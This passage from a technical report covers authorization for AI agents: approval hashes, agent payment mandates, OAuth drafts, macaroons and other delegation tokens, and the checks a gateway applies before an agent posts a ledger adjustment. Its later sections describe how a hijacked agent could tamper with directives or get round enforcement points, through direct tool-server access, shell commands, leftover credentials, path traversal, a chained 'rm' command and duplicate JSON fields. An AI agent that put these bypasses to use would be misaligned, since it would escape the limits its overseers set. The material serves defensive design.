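- `authority_hash` = SHA-256(canonical(["mission-authority-set", *s*, Authority Set]))

The lists in brackets are shorthand for small JSON objects. The canonical form specifies details such as spacing and field order, so two programs compute the same hash from the same record. The label prevents anyone from passing off one kind of hash as the other, and the address prevents them from reusing a record from a different server.

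Suppose someone changes $500 to $5,000 in the stored Authority Set after the manager has approved it. An auditor who recomputes `authority_hash` will get a different result, but needs a copy of the original hash to compare it with, one that the culprit could not also replace. Such copies may exist outside the authorization server, because every access token contains `authority_hash`. The standard token fields do not include `intent_hash`, so a company that wants the same assurance about the wording of the task should store a copy of that hash outside the server.

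The accounting system usually cannot recompute `authority_hash`, because the hash covers the full Authority Set and the token may contain only part of it. The system enforces the permissions in the token, which the server's signature protects, and uses the hash as a reference for later audits.

McGuinness makes clear that neither hash proves that the manager understood what she approved or that the screen was accurate. If a faulty screen showed a limit of $500 while the server recorded $5,000, both hashes would still match the records. An optional companion draft adds a hash of what the server recorded as the screen's content. This would help an investigator, but it would not prove what appeared on the manager's display.

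The hashes also do not show that the permissions suit the task. In the invoice example, the write permission is not tied to an invoice, and `authority_hash` would preserve that omission.

### Payment mandates

The authorization server keeps the record of approval for a Mission. In a purchase, the merchant and payment companies may need their own evidence of approval, because the customer could later dispute the charge. A *payment mandate* is a signed grant that they can verify themselves.

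Version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits this evidence into two mandates. A *Checkout Mandate* shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a *Payment Mandate* shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Earlier accounts, such as *Agents of Commerce*, use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" instead.

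When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs a description of the checkout and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model controls. The user reviews the purchase there and approves it, which produces the signed mandates.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider verifies it and returns a payment credential.
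4. The agent gives the merchant the payment credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant verifies the mandate's signature and checks that its hash matches the checkout the merchant signed.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout, then processes the payment. Signed receipts record the result.

Ordinary code has to make these checks, even if the merchant uses a language model to communicate with the agent. AP2 treats any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker.

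The Payment Mandate names the payee, amount and payment method, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. It also contains a hash of the signed checkout, which identifies the purchase without listing the items. If the merchant's signature were predictable, someone could compute hashes for likely baskets until one matched. AP2 therefore requires a signature that includes a random element.

The user may instead want the agent to buy something later, such as a pair of shoes once they go on sale. No checkout exists yet, so the user approves *open* mandates that set limits on the purchase. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* limits which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it prepares *closed* mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its private key.

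| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact purchase | Limits on a later purchase |
| Whose signature is on the closed mandates | The user's | The agent's |
| What the merchant verifies | The signature and the match with its own checkout | The same, plus the open mandate's signature and each limit in it |

The user's signature on a mandate may not come from the user's own key. AP2 also lets merchants accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a related specification for shopping through agents, allows a mandate to be signed with either a key tied to the user's payment credential or the shopping platform's key. If the platform signs, the merchant relies on the platform's claim that the user approved the purchase, so a compromised platform could fabricate approvals.

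An absent user also depends more on the limits being complete. If the user forgets to specify a shoe size, the wrong size will pass every check. To prevent several purchases under one approval, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so the other parties would need their own way to detect reuse.

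Merchants can choose whether to support mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, the AP2 extension applies only if both the merchant and the shopping platform list it among their capabilities. If they do, the merchant must refuse to complete a checkout without a Checkout Mandate, and the platform must verify the merchant's signature before showing the checkout to the user.

The invoice instruction resembles an open mandate because the manager sets limits without knowing which entries the agent will need to post. But AP2 as it stands would not suit the task, because a ledger adjustment has no merchant and no checkout to sign.

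Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, according to FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 mandates.

Mastercard maintains a similar specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which it developed with Google. VI describes a layered chain of signed credentials. According to Legal Context Protocol, the credential's issuer signs the first layer and the user signs the second. The agent signs a third only for autonomous purchases. The user's signature comes from a key on their device, so it is stronger evidence of personal approval than a platform's signature.

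When the user is present, the credentials let the merchant confirm that the user approved the basket and the payment. In an autonomous purchase, they give the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers.

### How far the proposals have progressed

OAuth 2.0 and Rich Authorization Requests are published standards, and many products use OAuth. Zuplo reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and VS Code can all run the authorization-code exchange described above. However, the Model Context Protocol still makes authorization optional.

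Among the newer proposals, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, also called Cross App Access, is the furthest along. Administrators can see that an employee signed in, but often can't see that an application then gave an agent a token. The grant addresses this by routing the agent's connection through the company's identity provider, the service that handles employees' logins. The provider checks the user and the application against rules an administrator has set in advance, then issues a short-lived credential that the agent can exchange for an access token.

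The OAuth working group has adopted this proposal, and Potaroo's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists its fourth revision, from May 2026. The standard is not final, but Okta, which sells identity software, already counts 25 early adopters, and the grant is now an official extension of the Model Context Protocol, as SC Media's *No more blind trust* reports. Okta released its own product for agents in April 2026, according to @IT's Japanese article *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか*. However, the approval comes from rules about which agents may use which applications, so it does not by itself limit an agent to one quarter's invoices or to $500.

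Proposals that focus on agents' tasks are at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents. The group that wrote it includes people from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It leaves open how a task becomes a set of permissions, and McGuinness wrote the Mission proposal to fill that gap. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines existing OAuth features without adding endpoints or token fields.

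*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate authorization protocol. McGuinness notes that this protocol now has its own mission object, with a proposal and an approval step. Two competing designs therefore now include a similar idea, but the working group has endorsed neither.

| Proposal | Standing |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and Rich Authorization Requests | Published IETF standards |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Adopted working group draft, already in products |
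| Mission-Bound Authorization | Individual draft, first version July 2026, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues' guidance | Individual draft, third revision July 2026 |
| Kumar's OAuth profile | Individual draft, second revision August 2026 |
| AAuth | Individual draft |
| AP2 | Specification, version 0.2 |
| AP2 extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol | Published specification, version of August 2026 |
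| Verifiable Intent | Draft specification, version 0.1, with sample code |

Mastercard plans to add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September and October 2026, partly to examine whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. She cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean accepting it. The 14 September meeting concerned a new way to tie a token to a key, using a general standard for signing web requests. Unlike DPoP, that standard can cover the body of a request.

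Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* reports that how to identify agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. It came up in the OAuth group, in a group on identities for software and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation. In *Cal for adoption*, Shekh-Yusef (2026) of the OAuth group asked members on 3 December whether to adopt a proposal that would let authorization servers announce that they require DPoP. The proposal is not specific to agents.

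The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet set requirements for authorizing agents. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In August it published a blog post about emerging problems, such as people sharing too many of their credentials with agents, and it later released a summary of the responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on identity, said more respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them. NIST plans to start with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. Galluzzo also warned against asking people for consent so often that they stop paying attention, which is a danger for any system that needs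 a new approval for every task.

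## Passing authority through a chain of agents

Agents often split a task among themselves. Asking the manager to approve every handover would flood her with prompts, so the agents need a way to pass on part of an approval she has already given. Suppose she gives the invoice instruction to a coordinating agent. The coordinator asks a posting agent to make the corrections, and the posting agent hands those for one supplier, Northwind, to a helper. The helper calls the accounting system using a directive that two other agents have handled since the manager approved the task.

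The chain needs two properties:

- Authority never widens. If *C*(*t*) is the set of calls that token *t* permits, every handover must satisfy *C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent).
- No agent along the way can alter the directive, or swap it for another, without the accounting system noticing.

A chain can have one of these properties without the other. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a directive since an agent signed it, but that agent may have widened it before signing. An agent may also narrow a directive correctly but send it in a form that the next agent can edit.

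### Why encrypted links are not enough

Agents usually communicate over encrypted connections, which stop outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit. But each connection protects a message only until it reaches the next agent. The posting agent decrypts the coordinator's message, works on it and opens a new connection to the helper. An attacker who controls the posting agent can change $500 to $5,000 before passing the directive on, and the helper then receives the altered directive over an encrypted connection.

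Jiang and colleagues call this *directive tampering*. They illustrate the danger with Microsoft's Agent Framework, software for building groups of agents, which can run in sequence. By default, each agent receives the whole conversation from the one before it, and no cryptographic link connects one stage to the next. They propose protecting the directive itself, so that the protection survives every agent that opens and forwards the message.

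### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a type of token for cloud services, called a macaroon, that provides that protection with HMAC, a single operation that needs little computation. HMAC(*k*, *m*) combines a secret key *k* with a message *m* to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

The accounting system starts with a secret root key *K* and a public identifier for the token, *id*. It then adds restrictions, called *caveats*, one at a time. Each code serves as the key for the next:

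```
s0 = HMAC(K, id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, caveat1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, caveat2)
...
si = HMAC(s(i-1), caveati)
```

A macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last code, which acts as its signature. In the invoice task, the accounting system adds the manager's limits as the first caveat, and the two handovers add one caveat each:

| Step | New caveat | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
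| Accounting system to coordinator | *c*₁: post adjustments to third-quarter invoices, between −$500 and $500 | *id*, *c*₁, *s*₁ |
| Coordinator to posting agent | *c*₂: supplier is Northwind | *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *s*₂ |
| Posting agent to helper | *c*₃: between −$100 and $100 | *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *s*₃ |

When the helper tries to post an adjustment, it sends its macaroon with the request. The accounting system uses the identifier to find *K*, recomputes the codes and compares the last one with *s*₃. If they match, it tests the request against all three caveats. An $80 adjustment to Northwind's August invoice passes. A $140 adjustment fails *c*₃, and an $80 adjustment for another supplier fails *c*₂.

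The helper can add a fourth caveat by computing HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄), without contacting anyone. To remove *c*₃, it would need *s*₂, which it never received and cannot work out from *s*₃. Removing *c*₁ is no easier, because it would have to rebuild the chain from *s*₀. It could add the caveat "below $5,000", but this would achieve nothing because the accounting system requires every caveat to hold.

The protection depends on what each agent sends. If the posting agent includes *s*₂ in its message, the helper can discard *c*₃ and use the broader macaroon. The posting agent keeps *s*₂ and can still post adjustments up to its own limit.

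Only the accounting system should hold *K*, because anyone with that key can create a macaroon with no caveats. This is inconvenient when another organization has to check the token. If a bank's gateway received the helper's macaroon, it would have to send it to the accounting system for verification or obtain *K*, which would also let it issue its own permissions. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and outline a public-key variant to avoid it. They also concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key delegation systems are efficiency and ease of adoption.

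A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within the limits set by its caveats. A *third-party caveat* can require further evidence from another service. In the paper's main example, the owner of a private photograph emails a link that anyone reading the email can see, but that works only with fresh proof that the person opening it belongs to a group at a different service. The finance department could similarly require proof from its audit system that an invoice is not under review.

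### Public-key chains

With public-key signatures, a company can let a bank check its tokens without letting the bank create them.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, applies this to the macaroon idea. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. The issuer uses its root key to sign the first block's contents together with a new public key. Whoever has the matching private key can add a block of further restrictions, again with a new public key for the next holder. The verifier checks the signatures in order, starting with the issuer's public key. If somebody has changed or removed a block, verification fails.

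Biscuit's specification calls for a temporary key pair at each step, which the holder should destroy after use. A holder can also *seal* a token so that nobody can add to it. The restrictions use a version of Datalog, a logic language, and a request must satisfy all of them. Datalog makes Biscuit expressive, but every verifier needs software that can evaluate the language.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a more specialized format for agents' tool calls. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which makes the reference software. An authorization server issues a root token that lists tools, limits on their arguments, and the coordinator's public key. The coordinator can then write a narrower token containing the posting agent's public key and sign it with its own private key, without contacting the server.

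The accounting system receives the whole chain and accepts the call only if all six of these conditions hold:

- The key in each parent token verifies the signature on its child.
- Each child is exactly one step deeper than its parent and does not exceed the maximum depth in the root token.
- No child expires after its parent.
- No child permits a tool or an argument value that its parent excludes.
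- Each child contains a hash of its parent.
- The caller has signed the call with the private key that belongs to the last token.

Unlike a DPoP proof, the signature on the call covers the tool's name and all the arguments, including the amount.

The hash prevents agents from presenting a token under a different parent. Suppose the coordinator holds two root tokens with the same permissions, one for the reconciliation and one for an audit, and derives the posting agent's token from the reconciliation token. If the manager later cancels the reconciliation, someone could try to present the posting agent's token as a child of the audit token. The signature would still verify, because the coordinator uses the same key for both, and the permissions would fall within the audit token's. But the hash would match only the reconciliation token, so the accounting system would reject the chain.

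Comparing permissions takes more care. Suppose `post_adjustment` takes an invoice number and an amount. The parent token permits invoices 2041 to 2043 and amounts strictly between −$500 and $500.

| Child token | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 2041, from −$100 to $100 | Yes | Both limits are tighter |
| The same invoices, from −$500 to $500 inclusive | No | It adds the two end values |
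| The same invoices, with no mention of the amount | No | The child must keep every argument in the parent's list |
| The same limits, plus a required `memo` argument | No | The parent rejects any call with an argument it does not list |
| Every invoice except 2044, with the same amounts | No | The child could reach invoices outside the parent's list |

The subset rule for Missions lets a narrower permission add constraints. The `memo` case differs because Niyikiza's format describes the exact shape of a call, so an extra argument makes the call invalid under the parent. Like Progent's rules, the format can limit only a call's arguments, so the issuer has to list the third-quarter invoices by number or redesign the tool.

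Niyikiza's March 2026 version of the draft also allowed limits written as regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The format had no general way to compare these patterns, so a child token could only repeat its parent's pattern exactly or replace it with a limit that the rules could compare. The June version restricts its core set to limits that software can compare by fixed rules. Those rules are still being formally verified. An automated search found no counterexample among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, but this does not cover every possible token.

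When Niki Niyikiza announced the June version on the OAuth working group's mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) asked why it did not use macaroons. He pointed out that a macaroon's holder drops the previous code when passing the macaroon on, whereas here the parent tokens stay intact and travel with the child. An agent at the end of the chain might therefore present the root token as its own. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the agent would also need the coordinator's private key. The parent tokens stay valid so that a coordinator can derive tokens for several agents and keep working itself. But an attacker who steals the coordinator's key can use the root token until it expires or someone revokes it. Niyikiza agreed to add the comparison with macaroons to the draft.

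Google DeepMind's proposed *Delegation Capability Tokens* also concern handovers between agents. According to Niyikiza's summary, the company's paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that each handover should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust within a bounded scope. Niyikiza presents the attenuating tokens as one way to implement that principle in a protocol.

### Binding the end of the chain to one action

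A token for small adjustments still leaves the helper free to choose which adjustment to make. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, adds a last token that permits one exact action. This individual draft describes three types of token:

1. A *Compliance Attestation Token* sets the maximum permissions for the task and the maximum number of handovers.
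2. A *Capability Token* passes some of those permissions to another agent. A chain may contain several.
3. A *Transaction Token* covers one action and should expire within seconds.

The Transaction Token can include a hash of the tool's name, its arguments and the system it will act on. The enforcement point hashes the actual call in the same way and refuses it if the two hashes differ. As with the Mission hashes, both sides must use the same canonical form. Coetzee ranks a mismatch in canonical form as the most likely serious flaw, because two different calls might then produce the same hash and bypass the check.

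SPT-Txn handles missing limits differently from Niyikiza's format. If the coordinator's token has a $500 ceiling and the posting agent's token doesn't mention one, the chain is still valid and the ceiling still applies, because the enforcement point combines the limits from every token in the chain. This works better with careless software, but only if the enforcement point reads the whole chain, since the last token alone doesn't contain the ceiling. Coetzee therefore forbids any shortcut for "trusted" tokens in the middle.

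The draft also requires a language in which restrictions can only narrow authority. If an agent could add a caveat meaning "allow payments", adding a caveat would no longer be safe.

Binding the token to an action protects against an agent that declares one action and then attempts another. If the helper obtains a token for an $80 adjustment and then reads a malicious invoice, the token does not authorize the attacker's action. But if it reads the invoice first, it may declare the attacker's adjustment as its own, and the token will cover that adjustment as long as the permissions do. Coetzee accepts that the design does not check whether the declared action is wise and cannot stop an agent from taking a harmful action that it has permission to take.

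The design also relies on a server to issue tokens. An agent's software presents evidence of its identity, such as a credential from the cloud platform that runs it. The server then grants only the permissions that appear both in the request and in its own policy for that software. Verifiers can check tokens offline with stored public keys. The draft is experimental, and its latest revision corrects two substantive errors in the previous one. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another Internet-Draft, shares the approach of SPT-Txn and Niyikiza's tokens and aims to converge with both.

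### Asking a server at each handover

The established alternative is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020. The posting agent sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents the manager's authority, and can add an *actor token* to identify itself. The server applies its policy and returns a new token, usually with a narrower scope. The helper repeats the process when it receives its part of the task.

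In the helper's token, the `sub` field names the manager and the `act` field names the agent now acting for her. Earlier agents appear inside that field:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper",
    "act": {
      "sub": "posting-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The accounting system can base its decision on the manager and the helper. Niyikiza notes that the entries for the posting agent and the coordinator are informational only. They may help an auditor reconstruct events, but they don't show what limits those agents had or prove that each handover narrowed the permissions. The accounting system has to rely on the server for that.

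Other drafts build on this approach. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a `delegation_chain` field that gives a verifiable record of each handover. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of token exchange in which agents never see the user's underlying OAuth tokens.

*Transaction tokens*, which the OAuth working group is developing, record who started a request and what they authorized. A request may pass through several services before it reaches the ledger, and each service needs this information, so the token travels with the request. Jiang and colleagues list these tokens, and a separate profile of them for agents, as possible building blocks for protecting directives. SPT-Txn is a separate design, despite the similar name. Coetzee's earlier revisions wrongly cited an unrelated OAuth standard as the source for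 transaction tokens.

A server can also store the whole chain itself instead of writing it into tokens. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that nested tokens are cumbersome and that their contents cannot be changed after they are issued. Their system stores users, agents, resources and delegations as a graph. When the helper requests an invoice, the system looks for a path from the manager to the helper and checks any conditions along it, such as an expiry time or a requirement for secure hardware. It also applies the company's existing access rules, so a delegation cannot override them. CapScope's host plays a similar role for the agents on one machine.

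The choice between the two routes depends mainly on who has to be reachable during the task:

| | Agents derive tokens themselves | A server issues each token |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | Handovers and checks work without the issuer | Every handover needs the server |
| Central visibility | The issuer sees the root token but not later handovers | The server sees every handover |
| Policy control | A new policy affects only new root tokens, unless the endpoint applies it too | A new policy applies at the next handover |
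| If the issuer fails | Existing chains work until they expire | No new handovers |

For an invoice task inside one company, a server is probably the better choice. The agents can almost always reach it, and the finance department would want to know which agents received permission to change the ledger. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the extra delay of an online check acceptable in most cases, because the check makes tokens much easier to cancel. Chains that cross companies are harder to run through one server, since each company would have to trust and depend on it. The two routes can also work together, and *Agent Delegation Chain* treats offline verification as a complement to an online delegation server.

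Offline chains can also be too large for a request header. One of Niyikiza's tokens typically takes up 1 to 4 kilobytes, and many web servers reject request headers larger than 4 to 8 kilobytes. The draft therefore recommends sending a chain of two or more tokens in the body of the request.

### Relays, transforming hops and endpoints

Software along the chain does different jobs, and Jiang and colleagues assign checks accordingly:

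| Role | Invoice example | What it may do | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A proxy between two offices | Forward the directive unchanged | That the directive is intact |
| Transforming hop | The coordinator, which divides the work by supplier | Rewrite or narrow the directive, then sign the result | The new directive against the original limits |
| Execution endpoint | The accounting system | Carry out the call or refuse it | The directive, its own rules and the call against the original limits |

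A relay can forward a directive about invoices without understanding invoices, but it should not be able to damage the directive, so the original signature has to pass through it intact. A coordinator turns one task into several, so it cannot simply forward the original directive. It has to add its own signature and show how the new directive follows from the old one. A proxy that silently rewrites a request is also a transforming hop, even if its operator calls it a relay.

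A compromised coordinator can't be trusted to check itself, so the endpoint has to repeat the checks. Even then, a valid narrowing of permissions can help an attacker, as it can in Progent. A coordinator with permission to adjust three invoices could pass on permission for only the one that an attacker wants changed. Niyikiza cites this danger as a reason to limit the depth of a chain, since every additional agent could also misdirect the task.

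### Subtasks that need more than their parent has

Strict narrowing works only if the coordinator starts with every permission that later agents will need. If the helper discovers that it needs an exchange rate from the treasury system, which the root token doesn't cover, the coordinator can't derive that permission, so somebody has to ask the issuer for a new root token.

A company could avoid such interruptions by giving the coordinator broad permissions at the start, but the coordinator may read messages and reports from all the other agents. If planted text hijacks it, the attacker gains the combined permissions for the whole task. Niyikiza's March version tried to reduce this risk with *delegation tokens*, which let an agent pass on permissions but not use them. A hijacked coordinator could probably have got around that restriction by creating a second key and issuing itself a token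 for making calls. The June version drops the distinction and only recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that act.

CapScope avoids the problem by checking a sub-agent's permissions against the ceiling for the task instead of the coordinator's own permissions. A server could do the same if it had a record of that ceiling. If it applied the company's general policy instead, it might give the helper access to the treasury system without the manager's approval.

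### Combining permissions from two parents

An agent may also receive authority from two people. Suppose the finance manager lets it read invoices and the sales director lets it email customers. A single tool that sends an invoice to a customer needs both permissions. Under Niyikiza's format, each call must rely on one chain from a root token to the last token, so the agent cannot combine the two chains for that call. It needs a new root token that covers both actions, so the issuer can consider whether the combination is appropriate.

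The rule doesn't prevent the agent from using the permissions one after the other. It can read an invoice with the manager's token, then use the director's token to email the contents. Both calls are valid, even though neither person agreed to send invoices outside the company. Checking each chain separately cannot reveal this. AgentCap's ban on certain combinations could catch it if both tokens belonged to the same session. A server that tracked everything the agent held could also catch it.

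Dividing a permission raises a similar difficulty. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a travel agent with a $5,000 budget gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it. This is a valid narrowing, but so is giving $5,000 each to the agents for flights, hotels and restaurants. Each agent's budget would be within the travel agent's limit, but together they could spend $15,000.

### Limits lost in conversation

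Now suppose the manager adds, "Leave anything a supplier disputes to me." The coordinator turns her instruction into a token for third-quarter adjustments under $500 and tells the posting agent to "post the small corrections". Neither the token nor the message mentions disputes. When the helper posts $80 against a disputed invoice, the signatures are valid, every handover has narrowed the permissions and the amount is within the limit. The accounting system therefore accepts an entry that the manager had reserved for herself.

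Jiang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, an agent may never receive the limit because the software shortens the conversation. Microsoft's framework, for example, can pass on only the previous agent's response instead of the full history. Second, several agents may each interpret an ambiguous instruction slightly differently, until "small corrections" includes changes the manager would not have called corrections. Both can happen without an attacker, and checking the signature would not reveal either one, because nobody has altered the signed directive.

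They recommend sending a representation of the original limits with the directive, all the way to the endpoint. This helps most when someone has translated each limit into a test the endpoint can run. For example, if the ledger records disputes, the rule could require `disputed` to be false. If the endpoint receives only the manager's sentence, it can confirm that no agent has changed her words, but a person or another model still has to decide whether the adjustment is within the limits.

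## Checking the directive where the action runs

The helper's adjustment now reaches the accounting system, along with a directive that several agents have handled. The manager's limits take effect only if some component checks the call against that directive and the agent cannot bypass the check.

### Where to place the checks

Jiang and colleagues compare three placements:

| Placement | Advantage | What can still go wrong |
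|---|---|---|
| Endpoint only | Simple | The endpoint misses tampering unless the original signature reaches it, a side path can avoid the check, and drift builds up unnoticed |
| Every hop | Catches problems early | A compromised agent will not check itself honestly, and every hop has to see and understand the intent |
| Both | Early warning and a final check | The endpoint still depends on facts that only the first component could observe |

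If the coordinator loses the $500 limit and only the endpoint checks the directive, the agents might spend an hour preparing $2,000 corrections before the accounting system refuses the first one. With checks at every hop, the posting agent could detect the missing limit immediately, unless an attacker controls that agent.

The draft favours the combination. It treats the endpoint's check as decisive and the checks along the way as extra protection. But the endpoint cannot determine whether the manager was at her desk when the request began or a background program sent it. Usually only the device where the request started can observe that, so the endpoint has to rely on that device's statement.

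### Following one posting

Suppose the company runs a gateway between its agents and the accounting service. The agent proposes a $480 adjustment to invoice 2041, which the supplier issued on 14 August. The gateway acts as a Model Context Protocol server, and the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids such a server to forward the token it received. Posting the adjustment therefore requires two tokens, one that the agent presents to the gateway and another that the gateway presents to the accounting service.

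| Check | At the gateway | At the accounting service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | The agent's token is unaltered | The gateway's token is unaltered |
| 2. Issuer | The gateway trusts the server that signed it | The service trusts the server that signed it |
| 3. Audience | The token is for the gateway | The token is for the accounting service |
| 4. Holder | The agent's key signed the request | The gateway's key signed the request |
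| 5. Expiry | The token is still valid | The token is still valid |
| 6. Action | The token permits `post_adjustment` | The token permits this kind of journal entry |
| 7. Resource | The token covers third-quarter invoices | The ledger gives 14 August as the issue date |
| 8. Arguments | $480 is within the limits, with no unexpected fields | The amount that arrived is within the limits |
| 9. Local rules | The agent has not exceeded the gateway's call rate | The invoice is unlocked and the entry balances |

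The first two checks go together because the verifier needs the issuer's name to find the right public key. Until both succeed, the verifier can't rely on anything else in the token. The protocol has the server return error 401 for an invalid or expired token and error 403 for insufficient permission. It uses bearer tokens, so the holder check is an addition to it.

A $740 adjustment would fail check 8 at the gateway. A hijacked agent might instead send its token straight to the accounting service, but that request would fail check 3 because the token is for the gateway.

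If the second token only identifies the gateway, the accounting service will accept any entry that the gateway may post, even one that exceeds the manager's limits, and the gateway becomes a confused deputy. The second token should therefore contain those limits, or the gateway should send the original signed directive with it. Sending the directive also lets the accounting service verify the original signature, as Jiang and colleagues want.

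### How agents get around the checks

All these checks assume that the agent has no other way to post. This property, *complete mediation*, is the "always invoked" condition of Anderson's reference monitor. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) makes it one of three assumptions behind any guarantee that every action has a verified authorization: every path has a correct enforcement point, the keys are intact, and the action that runs is identical to the one the enforcement point verified.

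The first assumption fails if an agent can reach the tool server directly. For example, if the accounting tools run on a server that holds the company's login and accepts requests from anyone on the office network, a hijacked agent can connect to it and bypass the gateway. The server should accept connections only from the gateway, or at least require a valid token itself.

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, is harder to control because it can do the work of many other tools. If a harness blocks only a `delete_file` tool, the agent can still delete the file by running `rm` in the shell. *Metis* (2026) cites a study showing that equivalent actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can go through tools with different permission checks. Products also use different names for the same action. In tests for *CATP* (2026), a system for authorizing local agents, Claude Code edited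 files with its Write tool, while OpenAI's Codex used a command that it reported as Bash, so a rule about Write would miss the Codex edit.

An agent can also bypass the check by using leftover credentials. If the accounting login is in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start, an agent with a shell can write a short script that posts the entry directly. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that servers running locally should take their credentials from the environment, so developers have to prevent the agent's shell from reading that environment.

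*ZeroGate* (2026) adds retries and background workers to the list of paths that need a check, since a queue might resubmit a failed posting an hour later without a new check. The paper recommends that an operator try to call the service directly with the agent's real credentials, then stop the gate and confirm that no other worker can post. Running the gate in observation mode, where it only logs what it would have blocked, can reveal missing connections but does not show that the gate can block anything.

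Developers can also miscount the paths. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, claimed that the system checked all 123. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43, and the paper withdrew the claim.

### Putting arguments in a standard form

A check can also fail because it reads a request differently from the software that carries the request out. Suppose the invoice agent may read files in `/finance/2026-Q3/` and run commands that start with `ledger-report`. A checker that only compares the beginning of the text would accept all three of these requests:

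| Request | What actually happens |
|---|---|
| Read `/finance/2026-Q3/../payroll/june.csv` | `..` means "go up one folder", so the agent reads a payroll file |
| Read `/finance/2026-Q3/summary.csv`, a symbolic link | The operating system follows the link to whatever file it points to, perhaps in the payroll folder |
| Run `ledger-report --month 8; rm -r /finance/archive` | The semicolon starts a second command, which deletes the archive |

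Checking for `..` in the text would catch the first request but not the second, whose path looks ordinary. Like CapScope's host, the checker must resolve a file's real location and split compound commands before it applies the rule. It should refuse any command it cannot split exactly as the shell will. A safer design avoids the shell and passes the program's name and each argument separately, so a semicolon is treated as ordinary text.

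The component that runs the request should then use the standard form, because it might interpret the original text differently. But an attacker who can replace the symbolic link after the check may still redirect the request.

Structured tool calls have similar problems. A JSON message might contain the same field twice:

```
{ "invoice": 2041, "cents": 48000, "cents": 4800000 }
```

When a message contains the same field twice, some programs keep the first value and others the last. A gateway could therefore approve $480 while the accounting service posts $48,000. The gateway can prevent this by rejecting messages with duplicate fields or by forwarding a new message built from the values it checked. *Faramesh* (2026) puts every action into a standard form before applying any policy, so differences in wording do not affect the decision.

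Under the latest revision of the Model Context Protocol, requests sent over the web must repeat the tool's name in an HTTP header, a labelled line ahead of the message body, so that network equipment can direct traffic without reading the body. A server can also mark arguments to be copied into headers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a gateway can then route or limit calls by values such as region or customer.

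The server must reject a request whose headers and body disagree. Otherwise, a hijacked client could put `read_invoice` in the header, which the gateway reads, and `post_adjustment` in the body, which the server reads. The server compares whole numbers by value, so 42 and 42.0 match. Headers cannot contain decimal arguments, so an amount would have to be in whole cents.

A value can be unsafe even when the two copies match, because the model or an attacker may have chosen it. The protocol therefore forbids treating headers as trusted input for security decisions. Older versions of the protocol do not require the comparison, so a gateway that applies policy to headers should reject requests that use those versions.

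### The enforcement points in use

The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 matters because many products use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. A server that uses the authorization specification must confirm that each token is valid and meant for that server. The specification lets the server decide which scopes exist, what they cover and which ones a call needs. It does not require an accounting server to compare an adjustment with the manager's limit.

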